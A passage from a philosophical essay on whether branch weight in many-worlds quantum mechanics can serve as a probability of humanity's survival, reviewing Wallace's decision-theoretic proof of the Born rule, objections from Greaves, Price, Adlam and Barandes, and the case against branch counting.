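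| Erasure | Successors with the same prize can lose every other difference between them | Making A match B, and C match D |
| Problem continuity | If an act is available, so are all very similar acts | The final theorem only |
| Ordering | Preferences form a consistent ranking | Linking A to B through their erased versions |
| Diachronic consistency | People agree in advance with what their successors will prefer | Carrying the successors' indifference back to the original choice |
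| Microstate indifference | People do not care about microscopic details that make no large-scale difference | Ranking the prizes themselves |
| Branching indifference | People do not care about branching that changes no prize | Letting successors erase results or split branches at no cost |
| State supervenience | Acts that produce the same physical state have the same value | Equating the final states of A and B, and of C and D |
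| Solution continuity | A very small change in two acts does not reverse a preference between them | Ruling out infinitely good or bad prizes, and covering bets with infinitely many prizes |

The logic of Wallace's proof seems sound. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015) reorganizes the proof to make it easier to check, identifies some problems, and suggests corrections. Its second part (2018) finds some of the concepts and axioms ambiguous and denies that the theorem shows it would be rational to decide by the Born rule. Most of the dispute is now about whether rationality requires the axioms.

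The theorem assumes that a person knows the quantum state of their branch. Wallace calls this unrealistic but says that knowing the weights of the outcomes is enough in practice. Nobody knows W, so even someone who accepts every axiom needs credences about W before using it to make plans.

### The contested axioms

One objection to branching indifference is that a person might reasonably care how many winners there are, and splitting bet C turned one winner into two. Wallace replies that nobody could act on such a preference. Branching happens constantly, whatever anyone does, and most of it probably comes from chaotic systems that nobody controls. It is also continuous, and physics supplies no exact number of branches to care about (the case against equal weighting also depends on this). This defense works well against a person who wants more branches, but less well against someone who cares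 which outcomes occur at all, since that does not depend on counting branches.

Diachronic consistency rules out conflict between a person and their successors. Wallace argues that people could not act without it, because plans take time to carry out and a plan is useless if your later selves will undo it. Ordinary life has exceptions, such as asking a friend not to let you order a third glass of wine because you expect to want one. But we treat such cases as lapses from rationality, and they are manageable because they are rare. Wallace thinks nobody could act effectively if every branching set people against their successors.

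The philosopher David Albert tested this axiom with a deliberately silly rule, which Wallace calls the fatness rule. Under this rule, people should care about each branch in proportion to its weight multiplied by their body mass there, because there is "more of" them in branches where they are fatter. Albert wanted to show that a person in a many-worlds universe could follow some other rule just as consistently as the Born rule.

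Wallace replies that the fatness rule makes people want to interfere with their successors. Suppose you weigh 80 kilograms and stand to win a prize worth 9 units in one of two equally weighted branches. The rule values the bet at 4.5. If your winning successor later gains 20 kilograms, that branch counts for 100/180 of the total and the bet is worth 5. You would therefore want the winner to overeat and the loser to diet, even though neither you nor they care about body weight for its own sake. Wallace imagines people hiring minders to make their successors diet.

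This is a convincing reply to Albert's rule, and it would apply to any rule that makes a branch's importance depend on something the successors can change for reasons of their own. The Born rule avoids the problem because when a branch splits, the weights of the new branches always add up to the weight of the original. A skeptic could answer that perhaps nobody can be rational in a many-worlds universe. Wallace says this is plainly false, because a person who follows the Born rule satisfies all the axioms. But his defense is stronger against constant conflict between a person and their successors than against occasional conflict. The proof requires them to agree at every branching, and someone who disagreed with their successors only over a few grave matters could still manage everyday life.

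### Greaves's caring measure

Wallace's proof is about choices, and it leaves open what a person facing a measurement should feel. Some many-worlds theorists have said that the person should feel uncertain about which result they will see. Greaves (2003) disagrees in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*. In Greaves's example, Alice is about to measure a spin and knows that one successor will see "up" and another "down". Both will be continuous with her in the ways that normally make someone the same person over time. If she asks which of them she will become, she wrongly assumes that she has a single successor, so there is no missing fact for her to be uncertain about.

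Greaves instead treats branch weight as a measure of how much to care about each successor. People normally care about their own futures because memory, character and causation will connect them to a later person. These will connect Alice to two later people, so she has reason to care about both. The numbers in the decision theory measure how much she cares about each, so the account is called the caring measure.

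To see how it works, suppose you hate olives and are deciding whether to sign a form. If you sign, your "up" successor will be force-fed olives and your "down" successor will get chocolate. If you don't sign, nobody gets anything. Suppose also that chocolate is as much better than nothing as olives are worse, so that you can score them 1, 0 and −1. If the "down" branch has a weight of 0.7, signing is worth

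(0.7 × 1) + (0.3 × −1) = 0.4

and you should sign. You know exactly what will happen to each successor, and the weights tell you how to trade one's pleasure against the other's disgust. Greaves is willing to say that there is "more of" the successor in the heavier branch, but does not think that successor is any more real.

A caring measure might also explain how experiments can support many-worlds. Without some role for weight, the theory implies little more than that every possible result occurs somewhere, so no result could count against it. Greaves argues that a person's caring measure fixes the odds at which they will bet on a result. People whose bets and beliefs are mismatched in certain ways are open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that they will accept one by one but that together leave them poorer in every branch. To avoid this, they should revise their beliefs about a theory after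 an experiment just as they would if the weights were chances. Greaves calls this a conjecture and notes that the argument has no force against someone who refuses to treat the experiment as relevant to the theory.

A related worry is that this way of learning will mislead some successors, since in some branches every experiment gives a freak result. Wallace answers with an example from outside quantum physics. Suppose the British government says it watches only one person in ten million, and critics say it watches tens of thousands. Anyone who finds they are being watched should conclude that the government is probably lying. If it is telling the truth, five or six people will draw the wrong conclusion, but it is still sensible to reason this way. The example shows that a good rule can be certain to mislead somebody, but it gives no reason to think that the people misled matter less. The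 caring measure needs such a reason when those people are your own successors in low-weight branches.

Greaves also weakens the original proof in one respect, because measurement neutrality is no longer obvious. It seems natural for people who feel uncertain about a single result not to care how the detector works, but people who care about all their successors might well care how many it will create. Greaves still rejects equal weighting, but concludes that the decision theory mainly shows that the Born rule is consistent, without forcing anyone to accept it.

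### Price's objection

The philosopher Huw Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions*, thinks the caring measure is the best version of the approach but still inadequate. If all the branches are real, people can have preferences about the whole set of them, and no particular preference is rationally required. Following the Born rule means multiplying what happens in each branch by the branch's weight and adding up the results. Someone might reasonably object to the weighting, the adding, or both.

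In Price's main example, a shark has bitten off his leg. A hospital offers to copy his remaining leg and attach the copy, with a small risk that he will lose that leg too or die. He agrees. He then learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body, take a leg from the copy, and leave the copy with none. The operation now seems much worse, because his benefit comes at the expense of a person who will certainly exist. Price says it would not help to hear that this person will wake up in a separate branch of very low weight.

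The example is meant to explain why weight normally matters. In a world with one history, we discount an unlikely disaster because we are confident that its victim will never exist. In many-worlds, we lose that reason, because the victim in a low-weight branch exists and suffers as much as anyone else. Price asks what other reason there could be to care less about that victim. Calling weight a measure of how much to care does not explain why we should care less about people in low-weight branches.

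Price's complaint about adding comes from debates on distributive justice, the fair sharing of benefits and burdens. Suppose a parent can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. The second plan makes six children better off and none worse off, yet many parents would choose the first because it is fair. A person with seven successors might feel the same way, and might also refuse modest gains for some successors if that meant letting another fall below a certain level.

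Greaves replied at a 2007 conference that the cases differ because a parent divides money among separate people, while the successors are all future versions of the person choosing, as in an ordinary gamble. Price answers that decision theory has never depended on who receives the benefits. A dying person can make sensible choices about what happens to a child afterward. Price seems right, and the point matters for human survival because most of the people whose lives are at stake are not future versions of whoever is deciding.

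Wallace offers two replies to Price. First, people can express much of their concern for unlucky successors by changing their utilities. If you think it is dreadful for any successor to lose a leg, you can give that outcome a very low utility, and you will then turn down many bets that others would accept. The proof allows this, although Wallace adds that he feels no inclination to do it himself. Second, people who would refuse a terrible outcome at any weight, however small, violate solution continuity, because a tiny change in weight would reverse their choice. Wallace thinks the physical case for continuity is very strong, but he admits that the proof could do without it if it allowed infinitely bad outcomes.

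The reply about a total ban is persuasive because the ban would probably rule out almost every act. Deutsch notes that realistic quantum states contain vast numbers of very small components, so almost any act probably leads to disaster in some branch of tiny weight.

Changing the utilities does not answer the example of the seven children. If seven successors are in branches of equal weight and each one's utility rises with money, any weighted sum will favor the plan that gives six of them an extra $100. To prefer the equal plan, you would have to score "$1,000 while the others get more" below "$1,000 like everyone else". Wallace makes this kind of move for another case, suggested by the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a student prefers physics to history but would most like to study each in half of the branches. Wallace says that studying history after such a split may be a different prize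 from studying it without one. But he concedes that decision theory could not get started if the value of every prize depended on how it came about.

Price's fair-minded chooser also violates diachronic consistency. Six successors would gladly take the extra money and the seventh would lose nothing, so the axiom requires the chooser to agree to it. Price's answer is that the axioms assume from the outset that only what happens within each branch can matter, which is exactly what he disputes. On this point he has the better of the argument. The theorem shows how to choose if you care about branches one at a time, but it gives no independent reason to care only in that way. (Preferences about how survival is spread across branches raise the same issue.)

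### If the proof does not compel

Adlam and Barandes (2026), in *Against Many Worlds*, question why anyone should be rational in Wallace's sense. Many-worlds theorists cannot answer that rational people are more likely to succeed until they have established what "likely" means. In some branches, people who ignore all good advice prosper throughout their lives. Adlam and Barandes call them "Costanza agents", after George Costanza in the sitcom *Seinfeld*, who does the opposite of what his instincts tell him and finds that it works. Anyone might have such successors, and replying that these branches have very little weight already assumes that weight matters.

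They make a similar objection to Dutch book arguments. In some branches the bookmaker unexpectedly fails to collect, so a person with inconsistent odds does not lose money in every branch. Dismissing those branches as improbable would be circular.

The objection is sound against anyone who hopes to derive the Born rule from pure logic. But ordinary decision theory has a similar gap. People who bet by the known chances can still lose, and telling them that they will probably win uses probability to defend the use of probability. Greaves follows the philosopher David Papineau on this point. Philosophers don't agree on why known chances should guide choices, and many accept as a basic fact that they should. In Papineau's view, many-worlds theorists may likewise accept as basic that branch weight should guide choices.

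Greaves supports this by comparing concern for branch weight with concern for one's own future. We each care especially about one future person, who will share our memories and plans. If asked why those connections should matter, we could say only that this is what it is to care about oneself, and that creatures without this concern tended to die out. Many-worlds theorists can give much the same answer about weight, since creatures who neglected their heavier branches have few descendants in heavy branches today. Someone could be indifferent to weight, or to their own future, without contradicting themselves.

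Price denies that the two positions are equally good. He argues that probability exists to guide people who don't know what will happen, so their using it this way is no more mysterious than people using a map to find water. Since many-worlds removes the uncertainty, its supporters have more to explain. This seems a real disadvantage, though not a fatal one. Someone who believes in many-worlds can consistently bet by weight, and the rival rules that assign each branch a number have serious problems. If W were known to be 0.10, that person could plan exactly as they would for a 10 percent chance. Another believer who cared about the spread of outcomes could plan differently without making a mistake in logic or physics.

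## Can branch weight be a probability without the decision theory?

Wallace's theorem starts from axioms about preference, so anyone who rejects those axioms has little reason to accept its conclusion. Other many-worlds theorists try to derive probability from an observer's uncertainty about which branch they are in, or from the symmetries of quantum states, and some simply add the Born rule as a further law. If one of these approaches works, a person can call W the probability that humanity survives without first settling how rational people bet.

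### Not knowing which branch you are in

Before a spin measurement, there is no unknown fact for Greaves's Alice to be unsure of. Lev Vaidman noticed that this changes after the measurement. *Does Probability Require a Single History?* (Baxter 2026) retells Vaidman's example. An experimenter falls asleep before the measurement, and a machine moves them to one room if the result is "up" and to another if it is "down". The rooms look the same inside, and each contains a sealed record of the result. Two people then wake up. Both may know the complete quantum state of the universe, including that someone wakes up in each room, but neither knows which room they are in.

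Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty. A lost hiker has the same problem when they have a perfect map but don't know where they are on it. Sebens and Carroll (2014) argue in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* that it arises even if nobody falls asleep. Decoherence in realistic laboratory equipment takes less than 10⁻²⁰ seconds, while a brain takes tens of milliseconds to process a thought. Everyone who makes a quantum measurement therefore spends a moment in a branch without knowing which one. The moment is too short to think in, but the observer can work out afterward what their credence should have been.

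So there is something for a probability to be about, at least after the split, but that doesn't settle what the probabilities should be. Adam Elga has argued that people in this position should divide their credence equally. In his example, Dr. Evil is on his moon base when he learns that philosophers on Earth have built an exact copy of the base with an exact copy of him inside. Elga says he should give a credence of one half to being the copy. Dividing credence equally among branches would mean ignoring their weights, which would contradict experiment.

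### Numbers from symmetry

The physicist Wojciech Zurek had already proposed a way to get the right numbers from entanglement. In its simplest form, as Sebens and Carroll present it, a particle is entangled with its surroundings so that "up" goes with one state of the surroundings, E₁, and "down" goes with another, E₂:

√½ |up⟩ |E₁⟩ + √½ |down⟩ |E₂⟩

"Up" and E₁ come together, so they have the same probability. Now swap the two states of the surroundings and leave the particle alone:

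√½ |up⟩ |E₂⟩ + √½ |down⟩ |E₁⟩

This time "down" has the same probability as E₁. Zurek assumes that a system's probabilities depend only on its own state, and that acting only on its surroundings doesn't change that state. The swap changed only the link between the particle and its surroundings, so the probabilities of "up", "down" and E₁ are unchanged. "Up" and "down" must therefore be equally probable.

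Sebens and Carroll find this argument compelling as a way to get the numerical values, but they complain that Zurek never makes clear what the probabilities are of. He describes an observer who doesn't know which result will occur, but in many-worlds every possible result occurs. They instead apply the symmetry to an observer who has already branched but has not yet looked at the result.

Sebens and Carroll's argument rests on what they call the epistemic separability principle. Roughly, if you are unsure which of several places you are in, your credences should depend only on what those places are like, not on events elsewhere. In their example, Alice's detector has measured a particle with equal amplitudes for "up" and "down", and she hasn't looked at the result. Bob's detector then measures a second particle, but only if Alice's came out "up". This splits the "up" branch, so there are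 now three Alices instead of two. If she gave every branch equal credence, her credence in "down" would fall from 1/2 to 1/3, although nothing had happened to her, her particle or her detector. They think it should stay at 1/2.

To see how the principle yields numbers, give Alice a second screen, which she can't see either. It could show a heart for "up" and a diamond for "down", or the reverse:

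Wiring 1: √½ |up⟩ |♥⟩ + √½ |down⟩ |♦⟩

Wiring 2: √½ |up⟩ |♦⟩ + √½ |down⟩ |♥⟩

The second screen is irrelevant to what the detector reads, so "down" has the same probability under both wirings. The detector is equally irrelevant to what the screen shows, so the heart also has the same probability under both. But the heart goes with "up" in wiring 1 and with "down" in wiring 2. Writing the wiring as a subscript,

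P₁(up) = P₁(♥) = P₂(♥) = P₂(down) = P₁(down)

and each result has a probability of one half.

For weights of 2/3 and 1/3, they add another screen and let the surroundings divide the "up" branch into two equal parts. Here are two ways of wiring the screens:

| Branch (weight 1/3 each) | Wiring 3 | Wiring 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A | up, ♦, ♣ | up, ♥, ♣ |
| B | up, ♥, ♠ | up, ♥, ♣ |
| C | down, ♥, ♣ | down, ♦, ♠ |

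By the principle, the diamond, the spade and "down" are each as probable under wiring 3 as under wiring 4. Under wiring 4 all three occur together in branch C, so they are equally probable. Under wiring 3 they occur in three separate branches that cover every possibility, so each has probability 1/3, which leaves 2/3 for "up".

A single principle about credence is easier to assess than ten axioms about preference, and Sebens and Carroll's slightly stronger version also yields Elga's conclusion about Dr. Evil. But the principle plays much the same role in their derivation as branching indifference does in Wallace's, and it is open to a similar doubt. In its general form, it does not apply when a change elsewhere creates new copies of a person, because that person might be one of them. Bob's measurement does create a new copy of Alice, but Sebens and Carroll apply the principle anyway. They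 admit that the change could conceivably be relevant, and they call their derivation provisional.

Gao (2025), in *Global Branching and Everettian Probability*, attacks another assumption, that the whole universe divides whenever any part of it does. Suppose Alice and Bob are far apart and each hold one of a pair of entangled particles. If Alice's measurement splits Bob at once, then his particle already has a definite spin within each branch, and Gao argues that Bob's local state no longer contains the weights he needs to set his credences. This seems mistaken, because Alice's particle also has a definite spin within each branch, and Sebens and Carroll get the weights from a local state that includes all the branches. It is harder to answer Gao's other objection, that a proof about what observers should believe does not explain why detectors click as often as the Born rule predicts.

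The larger difficulty is that W is about future branches, and Sebens and Carroll agree that Alice has nothing to be uncertain of until the split has happened. They suggest that she should make the choice her successors will wish she had made. If a $20 bet pays $50 on "down", each successor who hasn't yet looked will value it at (0.5 × $50) − $20 = $5 and be glad that Alice took it. They acknowledge that this requires a rule that people should defer to their successors, and that it works only if each successor cares only about their own branch. Price had objected to Wallace on these same points.

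### Adding the Born rule as a law

Papineau holds that many-worlds theorists may take the link between weight and probability as basic, which avoids the decision theory. Baxter gives this view an exact form. In a theory with collapse, "an 'up' record will exist" and "my record will be 'up'" are true or false together. In many-worlds, an "up" record is certain to exist, but "my record will be 'up'" is not certain, because each later observer has only one record, and for some of them it is "down".

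Baxter defines a future-record variable, X, over all the later observers who continue the present one. For each of them, X gives the record that this observer has, so X is "up" for the one who sees "up". The theory then gains a postulate:

Pr(X = i) = |αᵢ|²

Baxter states this as a law rather than trying to derive it from the Schrödinger equation. Collapse theories have to do the same with the Born rule, and Baxter asks only for that allowance.

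An analogy with cards shows how a result that is certain to occur can still have a probability. Someone shuffles the four aces fairly and deals one to each of four players. The ace of spades is certain to turn up, but each player has only a 1/4 chance of receiving it. Baxter concedes that the cases differ. The card players are separate people before the deal and each will receive one card, whereas Alice is one person with several continuations, so "which result will I get?" has no single answer for her.

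The philosopher Jeffrey Barrett turns this difference into a dilemma. Each result should have probability one if Alice regards both later observers as her future selves, since she will see both, and probability zero if she regards neither as herself. Baxter replies that the claim with probability one is that some continuation will see "up", which is a different claim from X = up. English has no good way to express X = up in the first person, so Baxter coins a pronoun, "we-I", for a present speaker who has many futures. The need for a new pronoun suggests that the postulate says something less familiar than "there is a 60 percent chance that I will see 'up'", though it is not evidence against the theory.

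*Chance in the Everett interpretation* (2016) makes the bolder claim that branch weights are chances, because they already do what chances are supposed to do, and that chance consists in branching. Part of the support for this claim comes from Wallace's theorem, so it depends partly on the decision theory.

### Do the branches already presuppose probability?

All these proposals assume that branches already exist, and some critics think this assumption is the mistake. Decoherence leaves a little interference between branches, which physicists ignore because the amplitudes involved are tiny. In textbook quantum mechanics this is justified because a tiny amplitude means a tiny probability, but a many-worlds theorist can't use that justification before establishing the Born rule. David Baker, and later Richard Dawid and Karim Thébault, argued that the derivations are therefore circular, because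 they derive probabilities from branches that can't be established without probabilities.

Sebens and Carroll mostly set the problem aside, treating it as a question about how worlds arise rather than what the people in them should believe. Steeger and Read (2026) address it directly in *Everettian chance in no uncertain terms*. They assume a small part of the Born rule, that a branch has a chance near zero if and only if its weight is near zero. This is enough to justify ignoring the leftovers, but it doesn't establish that a branch of weight 0.6 has a chance of 0.6, so the rest of the rule has to come from symmetry.

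They use an old puzzle to explain how symmetry can do so. A factory makes cubes with sides between 4 and 5 centimeters. Someone who knows nothing else might spread their belief evenly over the possible lengths and estimate a side of 4.5 centimeters. Or they might spread it evenly over the possible areas of a face, from 16 to 25 square centimeters, and estimate 20.5. No cube fits both estimates, because 4.5² is 20.25. Ignorance alone gives no reason to prefer either estimate, but facts about the factory might. Suppose a machine cuts the rods that form the cubes' edges, and cutting slightly earlier or later shifts every length by the same amount, with lengths past 5 centimeters starting again from 4. If such shifts don't change how often each length comes out, the lengths must be spread evenly.

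The quantum argument has the same form. If the chances in a branching event depend only on the state of the system involved, exchanging the labels "up" and "down" should also exchange their chances. When the amplitudes are equal, the exchange leaves the state unchanged, so "up" and "down" must each have a chance of one half.

This breaks the circle because the premise is much weaker than the conclusion, though it is still a premise about chance, as Steeger and Read acknowledge. They also report that Dawid and Thébault have since narrowed their charge to derivations that claim to obtain branches without any probabilistic input, and that Dawid and Thébault recommend starting from a partial interpretation of their own. The two sides are now fairly close. Price would be less satisfied, because he asked why people in branches of very low weight should count for less, and treating such branches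 as negligible from the start does not explain why.

### Adlam and Barandes against every route

In July 2026, Adlam and Barandes argued that the problem goes beyond particular proofs. They say any law must enter a theory as an axiom, by deduction from the axioms, or by induction from experience, and that the Born rule cannot enter many-worlds in any of these ways.

They start with a jar of 100 marbles, 43 of them red. The fraction of red marbles is 43 percent, but that number becomes a probability only when somebody draws a marble by a method that doesn't favor any color. Many-worlds has no such draw, because every branch exists and no process picks one out.

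Adlam and Barandes object to making the Born rule an axiom because branches and observers are not among the theory's basic ingredients. They emerge from the wave function through decoherence. Similarly, a chemist who has derived tables and chairs from chemistry cannot then add an axiom that they are yellow, since their color has to follow from the chemistry. Many-worlds theorists could make branches fundamental, but their view would then lose one of its main attractions, that it adds nothing to the Schrödinger equation and the quantum state.

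They think deduction fails because no valid argument reaches a conclusion about probability from premises that don't mention it. The routes described so far support this view. Zurek's premises are about probabilities, Sebens and Carroll's principle is about credences, and Steeger and Read assume that some chances are near zero. In *Many Retrocausal Worlds*, even Ridley (2025), a defender of many-worlds, considers recent accounts vulnerable because they depend on probability theory.

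Adlam and Barandes also deny that symmetry is a good reason for adding such a premise. A dartboard looks the same however you rotate it, but you can use that to predict where a dart will land only if the thrower favors no side, so the symmetry that matters is in the throwing. They say many-worlds has nothing that corresponds to the throwing, so the symmetries of the quantum state have no bearing on what anyone should expect to see. This is their most important argument, because it applies to Zurek, to Sebens and Carroll, and, on the face of it, to Steeger and Read.

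The remaining option is induction: the Born rule has worked so far, so perhaps we should expect it to keep working. In a world with one history, this assumes that nature is uniform, which may be true. But in many-worlds, every possible sequence of past results is followed by every possible sequence of future ones. Somebody with exactly your past will see the Born rule fail tomorrow, and dismissing that person as improbable would be circular, as it was with the Costanza agents.

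### Baxter's answer

Baxter replied in October, mainly to defend the axiom. Baxter agrees that the proportions in the jar are not probabilities by themselves, and says this is why the theory needs a postulate. But a draw would not supply the probabilities either, because a process that selects one result could follow any rule. Collapse follows the Born rule only because that rule is one of the theory's assumptions. Selection and probability are therefore separate additions to a theory, and Baxter's adds only probability.

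The color of the yellow chairs is a physical property fixed by their chemistry, so an axiom about it might contradict the chemistry. The Born postulate changes nothing physical. The quantum state already gives every record a weight, and the postulate adds only that this weight is a probability. A law can refer to things that emerge from the basic physics without making them basic.

If the postulate stands, much of the objection to induction fails. Suppose someone repeats a measurement in which "up" has weight 0.9. After many repetitions, nearly all the weight belongs to observers whose records show "up" about 90 percent of the time. Their records make up only a tiny share of the possible sequences, but that matters only if every sequence counts equally. An observer can then test the law in the usual way, by asking how probable it makes the sequence they recorded.

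The reply about the chairs is convincing, but many-worlds and collapse are not as evenly matched as Baxter suggests. Price's point about the missing uncertainty also applies to the postulate, because before a split every value of X is certain to belong to someone. Adlam and Barandes are also right that nobody has derived the Born rule without assuming something about probability, credence or rational choice.

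### Surviving weight without probability

Suppose a quantum event tonight fixes humanity's future. Branches with a total weight of 0.10 lead to survival, and the rest lead to extinction some decades from now. Tomorrow morning, people in both groups of branches won't know which group they are in. If Sebens and Carroll are right, those people should give survival a credence of 0.10. Before the event, someone who knows all this has nothing to be uncertain about and can at most act on behalf of their successors.

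On Baxter's account, 0.10 is already an objective probability tonight. The future-record variable covers later observers, and a branch in which everyone has died has none, so the probability has to be of an earlier record. That record could be a reading of tonight's event, which people in both groups could live to see. Steeger and Read assign chances to the branches themselves, so for them W can be the chance of survival even if no one is left to record the outcome.

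If none of the routes works, W is a quantity but not a probability. Branches with survivors would still have a tenth of the total weight, just as 43 percent of the marbles are red. But W would not be a chance, so Lewis's Principal Principle would not apply to it. Learning that W was 0.10, or 0.90, would give nobody a reason to feel more or less hopeful or to change a plan.

Adlam and Barandes do not expect anyone to accept that result and still believe in many worlds. The evidence for quantum theory consists largely of statistics that the Born rule predicts, so it does not support a version of the theory that cannot account for the rule. A reader who agrees with them should doubt that the other branches exist, and should take "we survive in 10 percent of worlds" as a report of somebody's credence.

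## Why not simply count the branches?

"We survive in 10 percent of worlds" sounds as if someone counted the worlds and found survivors in one out of ten. The rule that gives every branch an equal probability, whatever its weight, is called branch counting. Neil Graham, a student of Bryce DeWitt, was the first to state it. The rule is appealing because people in low-weight branches exist as much as anyone else, but it makes badly wrong predictions about experiments, and the count depends on things that have nothing to do with survival.

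### A hundred measurements

Suppose a physicist measures the spin of a particle whose "up" result has weight 0.9 and whose "down" result has weight 0.1. The measurement produces two branches, one for each result, so counting branches gives "up" a probability of 50 percent. Counting would still give 50 percent if the weights were 0.99 and 0.01.

A single trial can't show which number is right, so suppose the physicist measures 100 such particles. Each trial doubles the number of branches, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) at the end, one for every possible sequence of results. The weight of a sequence is the product of the weights of its results. A sequence with 90 "ups" and 10 "downs" has a weight of 0.9⁹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻¹⁵, while one with 50 of each has a weight of about 5 × 10⁻⁵³. There are far more 50–50 sequences (about 10²⁹, against 2 × 10¹³), but their combined weight is still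 much smaller.

| "Up" results in 100 trials | Share of the branches | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 39 | 1.8% | less than 1 part in 10³³ |
| 40 to 60 | 96.5% | about 3 parts in 10¹⁵ |
| 61 to 79 | 1.8% | 0.08% |
| 80 to 100 | about 1 in 2 billion | 99.92% |

Someone who counts every branch equally should expect about 50 "ups", but physicists who do experiments like this get about 90. The gap widens with more trials. *Unified Quantum Dynamics* (Weidner, 2025) gives the example of 1,000 measurements in which one of the two results has a weight of 0.2. The branches where that result occurs between 100 and 300 times have almost all the weight, but they make up less than one part in 10³⁷ of all branches.

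Even if we happen to live in one of the rare branches, we would need the same extraordinary luck again in every experiment, because most of the branches that descend from ours, by number, will show about 50 "ups" in the next hundred trials.

### How many branches are there?

So far each result has had exactly one branch. The philosopher Simon Saunders points out in *Branch-counting in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics* (2021) that real detectors produce many more. A detector's vast number of particles constantly interact with one another and with the air, so a single "up" reading comes with a huge number of branches that differ only in irrelevant details. If every branch that exists counts equally, all of these should be counted. The ratio of "up" branches to "down" branches then depends on how the detector works, not on the particle's amplitudes, provided that neither amplitude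 is zero.

Turning the detector little by little can lower the weight of "down" to 0.001 and then to 0.000001, but the ratio of branch numbers stays the same until the weight reaches exactly zero, when all the "down" branches vanish at once. Nobody can align a detector perfectly, so "down" would always keep its full share of the branches. Yet physicists who carefully prepare a particle to be "up" find it "up" almost every time.

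The number of branches also depends on how finely you divide up positions and times, because a finer grid separates histories that a coarser one treats as the same. Jake Khawaja, in *Conquering Mount Everett*, quotes Wallace's view that interference returns gradually as the divisions shrink, with no finest grid, so asking how many branches there are makes no sense. Critics of many-worlds, including Adlam and Barandes, agree with Wallace on this. *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation* (2015) notes that the Oxford school of many-worlds theorists, to which Wallace belongs, rejects simple counting.

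The fraction of branches with survivors may change with the grid, because a finer grid may not multiply the branches with and without survivors by the same factor. If it doubled both groups, a fraction of one in ten would stay the same, and the vagueness of the total would not matter.

### Gaining numbers without gaining weight

Later events can change the fraction too. In one of Wallace's examples, someone measures a spin and then measures a second particle only if the first result was "up". One of the two branches has "up" as its first result after the first measurement, and two of the three branches do after the second. So if we count branches, the second measurement raises the probability that the first result was "up" from 1/2 to 2/3.

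The same thing can happen with survival. Suppose a quantum event leads to survival in a branch of weight 0.1 and to extinction in a branch of weight 0.9. The survivors later make ten quantum measurements, each with two results, that nobody makes in the other branch. Counting only these splits, there are now 2¹⁰ = 1,024 branches with survivors and one without. "Most worlds survive" has become true by headcount, although the surviving weight is still 0.1 and the measurements have saved nobody. If the headcount mattered, a cheap way to make humanity safer would be to build a machine that makes quantum measurements for as long as people are alive. (Wallace's axiom of branching indifference rules out caring about such a machine.)

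A low weight does not slow this growth. Weidner explains that shrinking all the amplitudes in a branch by the same factor does not change how it evolves under the Schrödinger equation, so a low-weight branch divides as fast as a high-weight one.

Branches in which humanity survives might not even outnumber those in which it doesn't. An Earth without people would still have air and sunlight, which constantly cause branching, so ten laboratory measurements would add very little by comparison. Which group is larger might depend on the weather, or on what the AI that replaced humanity had built. If "most worlds survive" is only a count of branches, it is therefore almost no guide to our prospects.

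One repair is to divide probability equally among the results of each event, then divide each result's share again when its branch splits. In Wallace's example, the three branches would get 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the first result would stay at 1/2 whatever happened later. But the repaired rule still gives each result 50 percent when the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so it disagrees with experiment, as simple counting does. Saunders also cites a proof by Kelvin McQueen and Lev Vaidman that the rule would let people send signals faster than light.

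### Saunders's equal cells

Saunders's own rule makes the count follow the weights. Choose a small amplitude, τ, and divide the quantum state into histories that each have an amplitude of that size. Each of these cells has a weight of τ², so an outcome with N cells has a total weight of about Nτ². It follows that

N(up) / N(down) ≈ weight(up) / weight(down)

Suppose the "up" branch has weight 0.9 and the "down" branch has weight 0.1. Dividing them into cells of weight 0.001 gives 900 cells for "up" and 100 for "down". Using cells of weight 0.0001 gives 9,000 and 1,000. The number of cells depends on the arbitrary choice of cell size, but the fraction in each branch does not, and it agrees with the Born rule. Later splitting doesn't change the fraction either, because it doesn't change a branch's total weight. If people survived only in the "down" branch, they would still have a tenth of the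 cells however many measurements they made.

The count has a small rounding error when a weight isn't a whole number of cells. Smaller cells reduce the error, but if they are too small, the histories start to interfere again. Saunders avoids this by following the histories for longer, which gives them more ways to differ and allows smaller cells. *Local theories with parallel realities and the epistemic view* (2025), which adopts this way of counting, notes that it matches the Born rule exactly only in the limit of infinitely many branches.

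Saunders's method of counting cells goes back to the 1870s, which is his reply to the suspicion that he chose the cells to get the right answer. Ludwig Boltzmann wanted to count the microscopic arrangements of a gas, but there are infinitely many for any given temperature and volume, because positions and speeds vary continuously. He therefore divided the range of possibilities into cells of equal size and counted the cells. Only the ratios between the counts mattered. Max Planck and Albert Einstein later used the same method in work that helped to found quantum theory. Saunders adds that he uses amplitude, rather than an arbitrary feature such as the number of four-leaf clovers in each branch, because amplitude determines the structure of the quantum state and therefore the branching.

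The precedent makes the method respectable, but it doesn't show that the cells are equally probable. Ridley objects that their equal probability doesn't follow from the basic postulates of quantum mechanics. Saunders accepts that someone may ask for a reason and offers Deutsch's symmetry argument, so the count still depends on the decision theory. The count's advantage is that it helps explain why physicists see the results they do, because observers in the great majority of cells see results like these.

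Khawaja objects that decoherence already determines the boundaries between branches, at least roughly, and that Saunders's cells ignore them. No single limit on interference would produce cells of equal weight. This objection seems correct but less damaging than it sounds, because Saunders's cells are units of weight, much as acres are units of area. A farm has no natural division into acres, but the number of acres is still a good measure of its size. Someone who counts these cells can say "we survive in one world in ten" and mean exactly that W = 0.10.

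### Khawaja's case for counting

Khawaja defends Indexed Branch-Counting, a rule that departs from the Born rule. Observers who follow it count the branches when they see the result. In Wallace's example, someone who looks right after the first measurement should have had a credence of 1/2 in "up", while someone who keeps their eyes shut until after the second should have a credence of 2/3. Because each observer counts only once, later branching can't force anyone to change a probability.

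The main argument for the rule is about accuracy. Philosophers often score a credence by squaring its distance from the truth, where the truth is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose that a person will have n successors and that m of them will see "up". If the person's credence in "up" is c, the successors' total error is

m(1 − c)² + (n − m)c²

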